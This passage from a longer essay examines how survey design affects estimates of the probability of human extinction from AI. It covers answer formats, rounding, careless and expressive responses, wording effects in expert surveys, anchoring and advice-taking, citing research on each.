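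A researcher can also help people estimate the risk by comparing it with events whose probabilities are known. In their conversation, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez how likely a person in the US was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than 1 in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she reasoned that stings probably killed more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. According to Karger, the correct figure was around 1 in 50,000, so her first guess was at least 20 times too low and her second was quite close.

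The example raised her estimate even though lightning deaths are very rare, so unlikely examples don't always pull answers down. She could use what she knew about allergies and stings to decide which event was more common, but knowing how often lightning kills people gives hardly any information about extinction from AI. Karger pointed out that this was one person answering one question, and that he did not know whether the method would help on average.

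The examples a survey shows also matter. They should cover the same period as the question, or respondents may compare a risk for one year with a risk for many decades. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, put the annual risk of dying in a flood in the US at 1 in 8 million, which adds up to about 1 in 100,000 over 78 years. If a survey asks about the rest of the century but shows the annual figure, respondents see a number about 80 times smaller for the same danger.

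Researchers could avoid numbers by asking whether extinction from AI by 2100 is more or less likely than a given person dying from lightning. The institute's two medians imply opposite answers, so the question would be informative. Morris lists comparisons of this kind among the methods the institute wanted to test. The answers depend on what respondents believe about the other event. If someone thinks that lightning kills 1 in 1,000 people and says that extinction is less likely, we learn only that they put extinction below 1 in 1,000. Telling respondents the true figure would solve this problem but would also show them a number that might influence their answer.

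### Testing which format is more accurate

Nobody can check an estimate of extinction by 2100 in time for the result to be useful, but researchers can check which formats give accurate answers about rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. If one format did much better for those, that would be some reason to use it for extinction too. Karger has suggested moving gradually towards harder cases, for example by asking how likely lightning is to kill someone 50 years from now. Past data are still relevant to that question, but less so than to the same question about this year.

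Morris describes two further tests for top forecasters with good incentives. One checks whether their judgements about tiny probabilities contradict each other, and the other checks whether they are accurate in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. The results could matter for policy because some advocates of precaution argue that if forecasters cannot tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, governments should treat a 0.000001% forecast of catastrophe as if it were 0.001%, a thousand times higher.

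A commenter on that post doubted that errors in the two directions were equally common. They expected people to say 0.001% when they meant 0.000001% much more often than the reverse, because people so rarely think about anything less likely than 0.001%. If so, people overstate very small risks more often than they understate them, and the precautionary rule would make the error worse. This was only a guess, though, and the institute's second survey suggests that a list of examples with tiny probabilities might produce errors in the other direction.

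By September 2024 the institute was running a large experiment on this, led by Pavel Atanasov. Early data from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking gave more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others. Karger warned that this finding might not hold up, and the institute does not seem to have published the results yet.

*The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) compared two formats for forecasting quantities such as prices or counts. The study followed 1,147 people through seven surveys and asked them some of the same questions in both formats. In the probability format, people say how likely a quantity is to fall within a certain range. In the quantile format, they are given a probability and name the matching value, such as a price that they think has a 10% chance of being exceeded. Extinction either happens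 or doesn't, so it has no such value to estimate, but a survey could ask for the year by which people think the chance of extinction will have reached 1%. It is unknown whether people would answer that more consistently than a question about the probability itself.

### Expert figures

The tournament participants also mostly answered in percentages, and Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the list of examples on them. He thinks the public's result should make people more cautious about the experts' figures, because the public had at first given roughly the same numbers. An institute employee predicted a weaker effect in both groups.

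The superforecasters' answers give this prediction some support, because they were clearly not limited to whole percentages. Their median for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001%, or 1 in a million, and among their nonzero answers for 2100, the highest was about 100 billion times the lowest. The AI experts' answers for 2100 covered a narrower range, with nearly all between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. That could reflect a real difference of opinion or less practice with small probabilities.

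Even a much weaker format effect could change how the two groups compare. A commenter imagined that the 1-in-X format might lower superforecasters' estimates by a factor of 1,000 and experts' estimates by a factor of 10,000. The superforecasters' 0.38% would then become about 1 in 263,000, and the experts' 3% about 1 in 333,000. The experts' estimate would go from about eight times the superforecasters' to slightly below it. These reductions are hypothetical, but they show that the disagreement between the groups could partly depend on how the institute asked the question.

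How much the groups converged during the tournament also depends on how one measures the difference. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap in percentage points shrank by about half, from 5.5 to about 2.6, while the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters' shrank by about a third, from 12 to about 8.

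Surveys by AI Impacts show that a question's wording can affect experts' answers too. In 2022, the organization asked one group of researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. It asked another group how likely this was to happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second outcome is included in the first, so it cannot be more likely.

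Different researchers answered the two questions, so none of them contradicted themselves, and chance could have produced some of the difference. But the much larger 2023 survey had the same medians of 5% and 10%, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely. The clustering of answers at round numbers probably exaggerates the effect.

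Scientific American reports that Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 survey, complained that it asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. His complaint is reasonable, because a vague question leaves respondents to imagine very different things. But the more specific question got the higher median, so adding details might well have raised the survey's estimates.

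Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading the questions. He said that many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, and that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. He also objected that some questions required respondents to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, which not all researchers believe. The second objection does not apply to the question behind the 5% figure, which was about future AI advances in general. The first could apply to any survey about extinction, including those of the public, because asking how likely something is suggests that it might be possible.

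Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts' research, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers see extinction as a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't show that the answers are free of the effect Dietterich described. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyse the risk carefully before they answer. If he is right, many of the researchers' figures are quick judgements, which are probably more sensitive to wording and format than estimates worked out in detail.

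The 2023 survey contains a much larger wording effect on a different subject. When AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When it asked the same about every occupation, the forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task should also be able to do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. The wording affected these researchers' answers even though the question was about their own field. AI Impacts could test how much their extinction estimates depend on the answer format by asking half of its next sample for a percentage and the other half for a "1 in X" chance.

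## Why people may state more or less than they believe

The probability a person states may not match how they describe the same risk in words. In the experiment behind *‘Immunity Passports’ for SARS-CoV-2*, people described their future risk of catching the coronavirus in words and also marked it on a slider from 0 to 100%. Those who chose "no risk" marked a median of 12.5%, slightly more than the 11% that AI Impacts found for AI.

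The slider answers still carried some information, because the medians rose in the expected order, from 28% for "lower risk" to 50% for "average risk" and 65% for "higher risk". But the answers in each of the four groups ranged from 0 to 100%. Someone who would say in words that there is no danger can evidently still give a number such as 12.5%. The question and its format can cause such mismatches, and so can the respondents' habits and motives.

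### "50%" as "I don't know"

The most common slider answer in the coronavirus study was 50%, which 10% of people gave. "Fifty-fifty" can mean that two outcomes are equally likely or that the speaker has no idea. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, noted that surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, had an unusually high number of 50% answers. In their two studies, these extra answers came from open-ended questions and disappeared when respondents saw a scale with explicit options. They concluded that some people write 50 to mean they don't know.

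Rounding could also produce many of these answers. Someone who rounds to the nearest 50% will write 50% for any probability between 25% and 75%. Kleinjans and van Soest modelled answers from the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, in *Nonresponse and Focal Point Answers to Subjective Probability Questions*. Rounding could explain almost all of the 50% answers on three of the four questions they considered.

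A person who rounded to 50% sees at least a 25% chance of extinction, while a person who answered 50% to mean "I don't know" may see hardly any danger. The simplest way to tell them apart is to ask whether their answer was an estimate. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next 10 years and to indicate whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. A survey about AI could add the same question at little cost.

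*What can we learn from the fifties?* warns that averages will be biased if researchers treat uninformative 50s like any other answer. In the 2018 survey on extinction from any cause, 13% of respondents gave a probability of 50% or more for the next 100 years. If, as an extreme case, they all wrote exactly 50 and meant "I don't know", removing them would lower the mean from 16% to about 11%. The median would fall from 5% to the 43.5th percentile of the original answers, which was probably still above 1%.

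*What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) spreads the surplus 50s over the other answers instead of dropping them. Both corrections require guessing what the people who gave them would otherwise have said. If those people have no idea, there may be no correct number to assign them.

### Rounding and heaping

Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, found strong evidence that people in the Health and Retirement Study rounded their answers, some much more than others. They proposed treating each answer as a range and using the person's other answers to decide how wide it should be. If someone answers every question in multiples of 10, their 10% could mean anything from 5% to 15%. If someone only ever uses 0, 50 and 100, their 0 could mean anything up to 25%.

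Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2018), in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, extended this work to interviews from 2002 to 2014, with an average of 107 answers per person. One question asked for the chance of an economic depression in the US within 10 years. Of the answers, 23.4% were 50 and 14.8% were 0 or 100. Only about 1% were numbers such as 2 or 98, which are below 25 or above 75 and not multiples of five.

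About half of the respondents gave finer-grained answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and about 5% did the opposite. Of the answers about the chance of having to pay at least $8,000 in medical costs in the next year, 7.1% were fine-grained numbers near the ends, compared with 1.7% when the threshold was $1,500. The two questions went to somewhat different groups of people, but the result suggests that some people use small numbers when an event seems unlikely and they know something about it.

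Rounding doesn't necessarily mean a person is unsure. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, studied a German survey in which people assigned probabilities to possible inflation rates, and found that 92% of households used only multiples of five. When asked for their main reason, 41% said the round numbers reflected their actual expectations, 24% that they wanted to simplify and 14% that they were uncertain. These explanations may not be fully reliable, because someone who has just made up a round number may sincerely call it their expectation.

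If rounding explains people's answers about extinction, those answers should cluster at round numbers, and the same people should round in the same way on unrelated questions. Rounding to the nearest multiple of five also moves an answer by at most 2.5 percentage points.

Reluctance to say "zero" could have a larger effect. *An interpretation of focal point responses as nonadditive beliefs* (2014) calls it unrealistic for anyone to know for certain whether an uncertain future event will happen. A respondent who agrees will want to avoid 0%. If they also tend to think in multiples of five, the lowest answer left is 5%, even if they consider extinction almost impossible.

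### Careless and insincere answers

Many surveys recruit people online and pay them to take part, and some of these people click through the questions as fast as they can. In December 2023, an online poll of this kind found that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "The Holocaust is a myth". Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* reports that when the center put the same question to a panel recruited by mail from randomly chosen addresses, only 3% of adults under 30 agreed.

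Suppose the true figure is 3% and 17.5% of the supposed young adults in the first poll agreed without caring what the question said. The poll would then have found about 20%, so a fairly small group of careless people can make a rare belief look common. Such people may also lie about their age or background to qualify for surveys. In an earlier online survey, 12% of people who said they were under 30 also claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine.

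Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, tested how well researchers can find bogus respondents. In a survey of 11,114 US adults in November 2024, 10% said they had visited the International Space Station, and 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist. 18% said yes to at least one of four such trap questions. An earlier Pew analysis put the share of bogus respondents at 4–7%, according to Courthouse News' *Study Finds Online Surveys Vulnerable to Bad Data*.

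Careless answers affect the mean and the median very differently. If a share *b* of the sample answers at random between 0 and 100, those people will average about 50%, and the overall mean will be

mean = (1 − *b*) × (mean of the sincere answers) + *b* × 50%

Suppose the sincere answers have a mean and a median of 1%, and 5% of the sample answers at random. The mean is then 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50% = 3.45%, an increase of about 2.5 points. Nearly all the random answers lie above the old median, so the new median is at about the 53rd percentile of the sincere answers. If many sincere people said 1%, the median will still be 1%.

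If 18% of respondents were careless and answered at random, they would add 9 points to the mean, and the median would be the answer about 61% of the way up the ranking of sincere answers. This could change the results noticeably, but by far too little to explain the polls on AI. If every sincere respondent had said less than 15%, about 59% of the sample would have had to answer at random to produce the median of 15% in the June 2023 poll.

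Careless respondents don't choose all numbers equally often, and many tend to say yes to everything. In Mercer's survey, 7% of people said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions, which hardly anyone could do truthfully. Removing everyone who failed a trap question reduced this share to 1%. Carelessness may therefore distort questions that ask whether people agree with a statement, such as the one on extinction in the AIMS survey, more than questions that ask for a percentage.

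Some ways of screening respondents make the data worse. When the researchers kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national voter database, the share who said yes to at least 10 questions rose to 12%. Many sincere people had refused to give their details, while some bogus respondents gave details that matched a real voter. Pollsters who ask about extinction could include trap questions and publish the results with and without the people who fail them. If carelessness inflates the mean, removing those people should lower it.

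### Answers that express worry or disapproval

A respondent who is angry at AI companies may write 60% to express that anger, even if they would say 10% when thinking only about the probability. Political scientists call this expressive responding. They have mostly studied it with factual questions that Democrats and Republicans answer differently, such as whether inflation rose under a certain president.

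*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) compared people who were paid for correct answers with people who were not. Payment reduced the gap between the answers of the parties' supporters by about 55% in the first experiment and 60% in the second. When people in the second experiment were also paid for answering "don't know", the gap was about 80% smaller than without payment.

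Their model explains why paying for "don't know" matters. Suppose a person must choose between two answers, one of which flatters their party. Let *p* be the probability they give to the flattering answer being correct, *c* the satisfaction they get from cheering for their party, and *I* the payment for a correct answer. The model measures *c* and *I* on a scale where the satisfaction of giving an answer that is certainly true equals 1. The person gives the flattering answer if

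*c* ≥ (1 + *I*) × (1 − 2*p*)

If people think the flattering answer has a 20% chance of being correct, they will give it without being paid for accuracy only if *c* is at least 0.6. A payment of 1 for a correct answer raises this threshold to 1.2, so fewer people will cheer. But if they think both answers are equally likely to be correct, the threshold is zero however large the payment is. People who have no idea therefore lose nothing by cheering, unless they can also earn money by saying "I don't know".

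Many people probably have little idea how likely extinction from AI is. If the model applies to them, they can give a high number to express worry or disapproval without feeling that they have said anything false. Others may give a very low number because they like the technology or dislike the people who warn about it.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret the payment experiments. Graham and Yair (2023) point out that payment may lead people to give the answer they think the researcher considers correct, an objection they also attribute to Malka and Adelman's *Expressive Survey Responding* (2022). If so, payment may narrow the gap without revealing what people believe. In their work on election fraud claims, Graham and Yair found little sign that Republicans were exaggerating. In one set of tests, no estimate of exaggeration among Republicans exceeded two percentage points, and three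 of the five went in the opposite direction from what exaggeration would predict.

Researchers can avoid the objection by paying respondents for accurate forecasts, because neither the researcher nor the respondent knows the correct answer yet. Graham used this method to study views of the economy after Donald Trump won the presidency. He found no evidence of expressive responding, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*.

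PoliSciData's *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias* reports that Graham has also reanalysed 44 studies with 242 questions. On average, treatments meant to reduce expressive responding shrank the measured partisan bias by about 25%. If people were cheering for their side, the effect would probably be larger among those with a stronger party identity, but he found no evidence of this.

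These studies measured gaps between parties, so applying them to extinction is speculative. If expression accounted for a quarter of an 11% answer, about 8% would remain. If it accounted for 80% of the answer, the largest reduction Bullock and colleagues found, about 2% would remain, which is still a serious risk. Expressive answers should also depend more on how people feel about AI than on the details of the question. Someone who writes 60% in protest will probably write about the same number whether the time limit is 10 years or 100.

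### Scenarios that are easy to imagine

Films and novels have given many people a detailed picture of machines that turn against humanity. A vivid story can seem more likely than a vague description that includes it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a well-known example in 1983. One group estimated the probability of a flood in North America that would kill more than a thousand people, and another estimated the probability of such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first group's question also covered floods caused by earthquakes in California.

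AI researchers' answers showed a similar pattern when the question named loss of control as the cause of extinction. Vividness differs from carelessness and expressive responding because it may change what a person believes, at least for a moment. Someone who has just pictured robots hunting people may sincerely think that extinction is 20% likely. Paying them to answer honestly would not lower their estimate, but the estimate might well be lower a few weeks later, when the picture has faded.

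### Reasons to state too little

Respondents can also state a lower number than they believe. Someone who thinks extinction is 30% likely may say 10% for fear of sounding hysterical. Others may feel they ought to be hopeful, as Lina Khan did. There seems to be little direct evidence on how common this is. If it is common, people should give higher numbers in an anonymous online form than to an interviewer.

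Some people also treat small chances as zero. In *Responses to provision of personalised cancer risk information*, researchers told members of the public their risk of breast or colon cancer over the next 10 years. One woman noted that her risk was "not even 1%" and said she didn't need to worry about colon cancer. Someone who thinks about extinction this way may answer 0% even though they believe there is a small chance.

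The same interviews suggest that people differ greatly in what they consider a high risk. When the researchers asked what would count as one, the answers ranged from 0.5% to 60%. The most common answer was 10%, and over half of the participants could not clearly explain their choice. So if two people both put the chance of extinction at 5%, one may mean that it is dangerously high and the other that it is reassuringly low.

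Rounding down to zero hardly affects the mean. In the June 2023 poll, 13% of people said exactly zero. If all of them believed the chance was 0.4%, their rounding lowered the mean by only about 0.05 points. Errors in the other direction can be much larger. Someone who believes 1% but writes 50% to mean "I don't know" is off by 49 points, enough to offset more than 120 people who round 0.4% down to zero. The mean can therefore be too high even if many more people understate their belief than overstate it.

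Understating the probability for fear of sounding alarmist could distort the mean more than rounding does, because it affects people who believe the probability is high. If a tenth of respondents said 10% when they believed 30%, the mean would be two percentage points too low.

### What may lie behind a stated number

One view is that people believe extinction is unlikely but overstate its probability. The reader who objected to AI Impacts' median of 11% suspected this. The view is plausible given the people who chose "no risk" and then marked 12.5% on a slider, and the much lower answers in the 1-in-X form. Its main weakness is that none of the causes above clearly produces such a large effect. Careless people are too few to move the median from near zero to 11%, and ordinary rounding changes answers too little.

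A second view is that people mean roughly what they say but don't act on it, perhaps because they have more urgent problems or see nothing useful they could do. This view explains the 1-in-X answers less well, unless that format confused people.

On a third view, most people have no settled probability in mind and come up with one when surveyed. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that many Americans had no real opinion on some of the issues pollsters asked about, but answered anyway. In 1992, John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed that people usually have several conflicting thoughts about an issue and answer based on whichever come to mind. The same person might say 30% in one interview after thinking of a film about hostile AI, and 2% in the next after thinking of a chatbot that can't count letters.

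Malka and Adelman also discuss such "top-of-the-head" models because they complicate the idea of an insincere answer. A person who had no belief before being asked cannot misreport one. Similarly, *Partisan Bias in Surveys* notes that differences in people's answers about political facts don't show how far those answers reflect beliefs they already held.

This third view best fits the large effects of wording and format, but people may still know something about their own opinions. Someone may be sure that extinction is unlikely and that nuclear war is a greater danger, yet have no reason to choose 1% over 10%. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, let people give a range for their chance of developing dementia, and nearly half had no precise probability in mind. People know far more about dementia than about extinction from AI, so even more of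 them may need a range when asked about extinction.

Several tests could help to tell these views apart:

| Test | Low credence, overstated | Substantial credence | No settled credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same people again a few weeks later | Similar answers, if a fixed habit inflates them | Similar answers | Many large changes |
| Offer "I don't know" and remove careless answers | Much lower answers | Little change | Many people choose "I don't know" |
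| Ask for a range as well as a number | Narrow ranges near zero | Ranges that exclude very small chances | Wide ranges |

Repeat interviews are especially useful for testing whether people have a settled credence. Suppose that each answer consists of a person's usual answer plus a random deviation on the day. The correlation between two interviews is 1 if the first answer predicts the second perfectly and 0 if it is no help at all. In this simple model,

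correlation = variance of usual answers / (variance of usual answers + variance of daily deviations)

where variance measures how widely a quantity is spread. If the usual answers have a variance of 100 and the daily deviations a variance of 300, the correlation is only 0.25. Most of the differences between people in a single survey would then come from chance, even if the median stayed at 11% every time. A steady median in repeated polls is therefore no proof that individuals have steady beliefs.

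People may also change their minds for good reasons between two interviews, for example after the warnings of September 2026. A third interview can help separate real changes from chance. If opinions really shift over time, the first and third answers should differ more than the first and second, but if people make up a new answer each time, all pairs should differ by about the same amount. Converse found the second pattern on some questions in the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960.

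Stable answers are harder to interpret, because people's habits can be more stable than their beliefs. Dovern and Glas found that only 21–27% of people in the German survey gave the same inflation forecast in two consecutive months, but about 90% used the same share of multiples of five. Some of the changed forecasts may have been reasonable responses to news about prices. Giustinelli and colleagues found that 78% of respondents were in the same rounding category in 2014 as in 2002, or in a neighbouring one. Someone who always writes 50 when they don't know will give 50% for extinction every time they are asked, without believing it.

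A good study would therefore ask the same people at least three times, and ask each time whether the number was a real estimate and what range they consider plausible. The three views can each be right about different people. Someone who repeats 10% and gives a range of 5–15% probably means it. If someone says 10%, then 40%, then 1%, and says each time that they don't know, they probably have no settled estimate. A median of 11% could come from any mixture of these two kinds of people.

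## How a cited number pulls an estimate

People with no settled estimate can easily start from a number they have just read. If a survey mentions that experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 5%, answers may move towards 5% for two reasons. One is advice-taking, in which people treat the figure as evidence because experts presumably know something about the subject. The other is anchoring, in which a number shifts people's answers even when it carries no information, such as one picked by spinning a wheel.

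Both processes can lower answers as well as raise them. If everyone moved a third of the way towards 5%, someone who would have said zero would say 1.7%, and someone who would have said 50% would say 35%. In the June 2023 poll on extinction from AI, the median would fall from 15% to about 12% and the mean from 26% to 19%. So a lower answer after an alarming expert figure doesn't show that anyone was irrational or insincere.

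### The wheel of fortune

The best-known demonstration of anchoring is in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They had secretly rigged it to stop at 10 or 65, according to *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect*. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

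The anchoring index expresses the strength of the pull as a single number:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

Researchers can also measure the pull of each anchor separately if a third group sees no anchor. Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman did this in 1995 with questions such as the length of the Mississippi. The median estimate was 800 miles without an anchor, 300 after a question that mentioned 70 miles, and 1,500 after one that mentioned 2,000 miles. The low anchor moved the median 500 of the 730 miles between 800 and 70, or 0.68 of the way, and the high anchor moved it 700 of the 1,200 miles between 800 and 2,000, or 0.58 of the way.

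Anchors can also come from a person's own thinking. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then didn't raise that result enough.

People estimating a probability may start from 50%. In another experiment, one group named values for 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% or a 90% chance of being too high. A second group, asked to give odds on those values, should have answered about 9 to 1, but their median was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the second group may have anchored on even odds. Someone who hasn't seen any number could start at 50% for extinction, work downwards, and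 stop at 15% because they have run out of reasons to go lower.

How people break up a problem can have a similar effect. In a study by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred betting on seven successful draws in a row, each with a 90% chance, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance, even though all seven succeed only 48% of the time. If an argument for extinction consists of seven steps that each sound 90% likely, listeners may overestimate the probability of its conclusion. They may underestimate the risk if they think of many separate routes to extinction. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each add up to almost 10%, but people who anchor on 1% will probably say less.

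### Anchors and nuclear war

The African countries question is a poor model for extinction because hardly anyone cares about the answer. The closest precedent is a study of nuclear war, which many people feared and had already thought about. Plous, in *Anchoring and Adjustment*, describes how he gave several versions of a survey to more than 2,000 people between January 1985 and May 1987. He randomized nothing as visible as a wheel. The anchor was simply part of a question:

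| Group | First question | Second question | Estimate compared with no anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low anchor | Is the chance of a US–Soviet nuclear war greater or less than 1%? | Best estimate in percent | Lower |
| High anchor | Is it greater or less than 90% (99% in one version)? | Best estimate in percent | Higher |
| No anchor | None | Best estimate in percent | – |

Plous describes the influence as strong in every version of the survey. It did not differ significantly between people who estimated the chance of a war and people who estimated the chance of no war. It also did not seem to depend on how much respondents knew about nuclear issues or how worried they were. His chapter gives the direction of the differences but no group averages, so it provides no anchoring index to compare with the wheel's 0.36.

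The result for the low anchor is the most relevant to the 5% figure. People gave lower estimates of a catastrophe's probability when a question mentioned 1%, even though the question didn't claim that anyone believed that number. A survey about AI could lower estimates in the same way by mentioning 5% to people who would otherwise say 15%. The study also makes it less likely that concern about a risk protects people from this effect.

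Still, respondents could have taken the 1% or the 90% as a hint. People usually assume that a question makes sense, and it would be odd to ask whether the chance exceeds 90% if everyone knew it was tiny. A questionnaire gives respondents no reason to think the number is arbitrary, whereas a visible wheel does.

The two influences are even harder to separate in a study of house prices by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. They let estate agents inspect a house in Tucson that an appraiser had valued at $135,000, and gave them information packs that differed only in the listing price. The agents' mean valuation was $114,204 when the listing price was $119,900 and $128,754 when it was $149,900, which gives an index of about 0.49. The agents had some reason to use the listing price, because it carries some information. But only 1 in 10 named it among their top three considerations, according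 to Plous. Asking survey respondents whether an expert figure influenced them may therefore reveal little.

### Explanations and replications

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust until they reach a plausible value, but stop too early. Someone who starts at 90% may stop at the upper end of the range they find plausible, and someone who starts at 1% may stop at the lower end. On this account, an anchor can shift an estimate most when a person considers a wide range of answers plausible, as many people probably do for extinction.

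Another explanation is that comparing the risk with a number brings to mind evidence that fits that number, which then affects the estimate. People considering whether the risk is above 90% may think of hostile robots and reckless companies, while people considering whether it is above 1% may think of off switches and failed doomsday predictions. If this is right, the anchor briefly changes what people believe as well as what they say.

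In the third explanation, scale distortion, the cited number changes how people use the response scale but not what they believe about the risk. After considering 90%, people may feel that 20% is a small number and use it for a risk they would otherwise have called 10%. Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon, who defended this view in 2012, found no anchoring when the anchor and the answer were in different units. If this explanation is right, an expert figure of 5% should have little effect on answers given as "1 in X", which a survey could easily test.

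Recent tests have cast doubt on all of these explanations. In *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory* (2019), Harris, Blower and colleagues did not find a result that should appear if anchoring is caused by evidence that fits the anchor. In *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (2025), Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested whether people with less time to adjust stay closer to the anchor. They found no such effect in four studies with 898 people. Anchoring disappeared in the two studies that used a visual scale or a choice between two options. Sliders might therefore reduce anchoring in surveys more than text boxes do, but nobody seems to have tested this with questions about extinction.

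By contrast, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered study of 1,968 people, found that anchors had more influence when participants had to concentrate on something else at the same time. Its results mostly favour the explanation that people adjust from the anchor, or that anchors matter more when estimates are noisy, over the explanation that people recall evidence that fits the anchor. Röseler and colleagues also consider some form of adjustment the most promising idea, though they would discard the current version.

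The anchoring effect is much better established than its explanation. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 psychology findings with 6,344 people in 36 samples, and anchoring was one of the ten that replicated consistently. The anchoring questions were about quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago. In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 results and found an average effect of 0.825 standard deviations, which remained large after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results. If answers follow a bell curve, an effect of this size puts the average answer in a high-anchor group above about 80% of the answers in a low-anchor group.

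But the effect varied greatly between studies, and Schley and Weingarten report that it may be reduced or absent for random numbers like those that made the wheel so striking. It may also be weak or absent when people see a number in passing. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reaches a similar conclusion about numbers that have nothing to do with the question. Collins reports in *Replicating anchoring effects* that when Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated a famous experiment on the prices people would pay for ordinary goods, they found only very weak anchoring, and none for lotteries.

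The metastudy also found that anchors have less effect when they seem less informative about the right answer. Much of what psychologists call anchoring may therefore be a crude form of advice-taking, in which people suspect that the number is there for a reason. This can't explain all anchoring, because in experiments by George Quattrone and colleagues, people gave higher estimates of San Francisco's average temperature after considering whether it was above or below 558 degrees, and nobody could have taken that for a sensible hint. An expert figure looks highly informative, so the evidence that random numbers have weak effects is no reason to expect a weak effect from "experts say 5%".

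### How far people follow advice

Studies of advice-taking usually ask for a first estimate, show the participant someone else's estimate and let them revise their own. The weight on advice is the share of the distance they move:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If someone first says 11%, hears that experts say 5% and changes their answer to 9%, the weight is (9 − 11) / (5 − 11) = 0.33. A weight of 0 means they kept their first answer, and 1 means they adopted the experts' figure. A negative weight means they moved away from that figure, as a person who distrusts AI researchers might. The weight is undefined if their first answer was 5%, and if it was close to 5%, a small change in their answer can change the weight a lot.

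Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice taking in decision making*, found that people moved their estimates only about 30% of the way toward the advice they received. Bailey and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, put the average across many experiments at about 39%. People may favour their own estimates because they generally know the reasons for them but not the adviser's reasons.

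People could move a third of the way toward the advice on average because everyone moves that far, or because a third of them adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. In the second case, a survey that shows people the figure of 5% would get many more answers at exactly 5%, and the other answers would stay the same.

These weights are about the same size as the wheel's anchoring index of 0.36. When a study has a no-anchor group, the two measures use the same formula, except that the anchoring index uses that group's median in place of the first estimate. An estimate that moves a third of the way toward a cited number is therefore not evidence for one process over the other.

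### What a Bayesian would do

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a credence should change with new evidence. It says that

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the odds are those in favour of extinction, *p*/(1 − *p*), and the likelihood ratio says how much more probable the evidence would be if extinction were going to happen than if it were not. If experts would be equally likely to say 5% in both cases, the ratio is 1 and their figure should change nothing. Someone who goes from 11% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 0.43. They are treating the experts' answer as more than twice as likely in a world where humanity survives.

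Few people can estimate such a ratio directly. A simpler approach is to treat a person's own number and the experts' number as two imprecise measurements of what a fully informed person would say. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the best weight for the experts is

weight = own error variance / (own error variance + experts' error variance)

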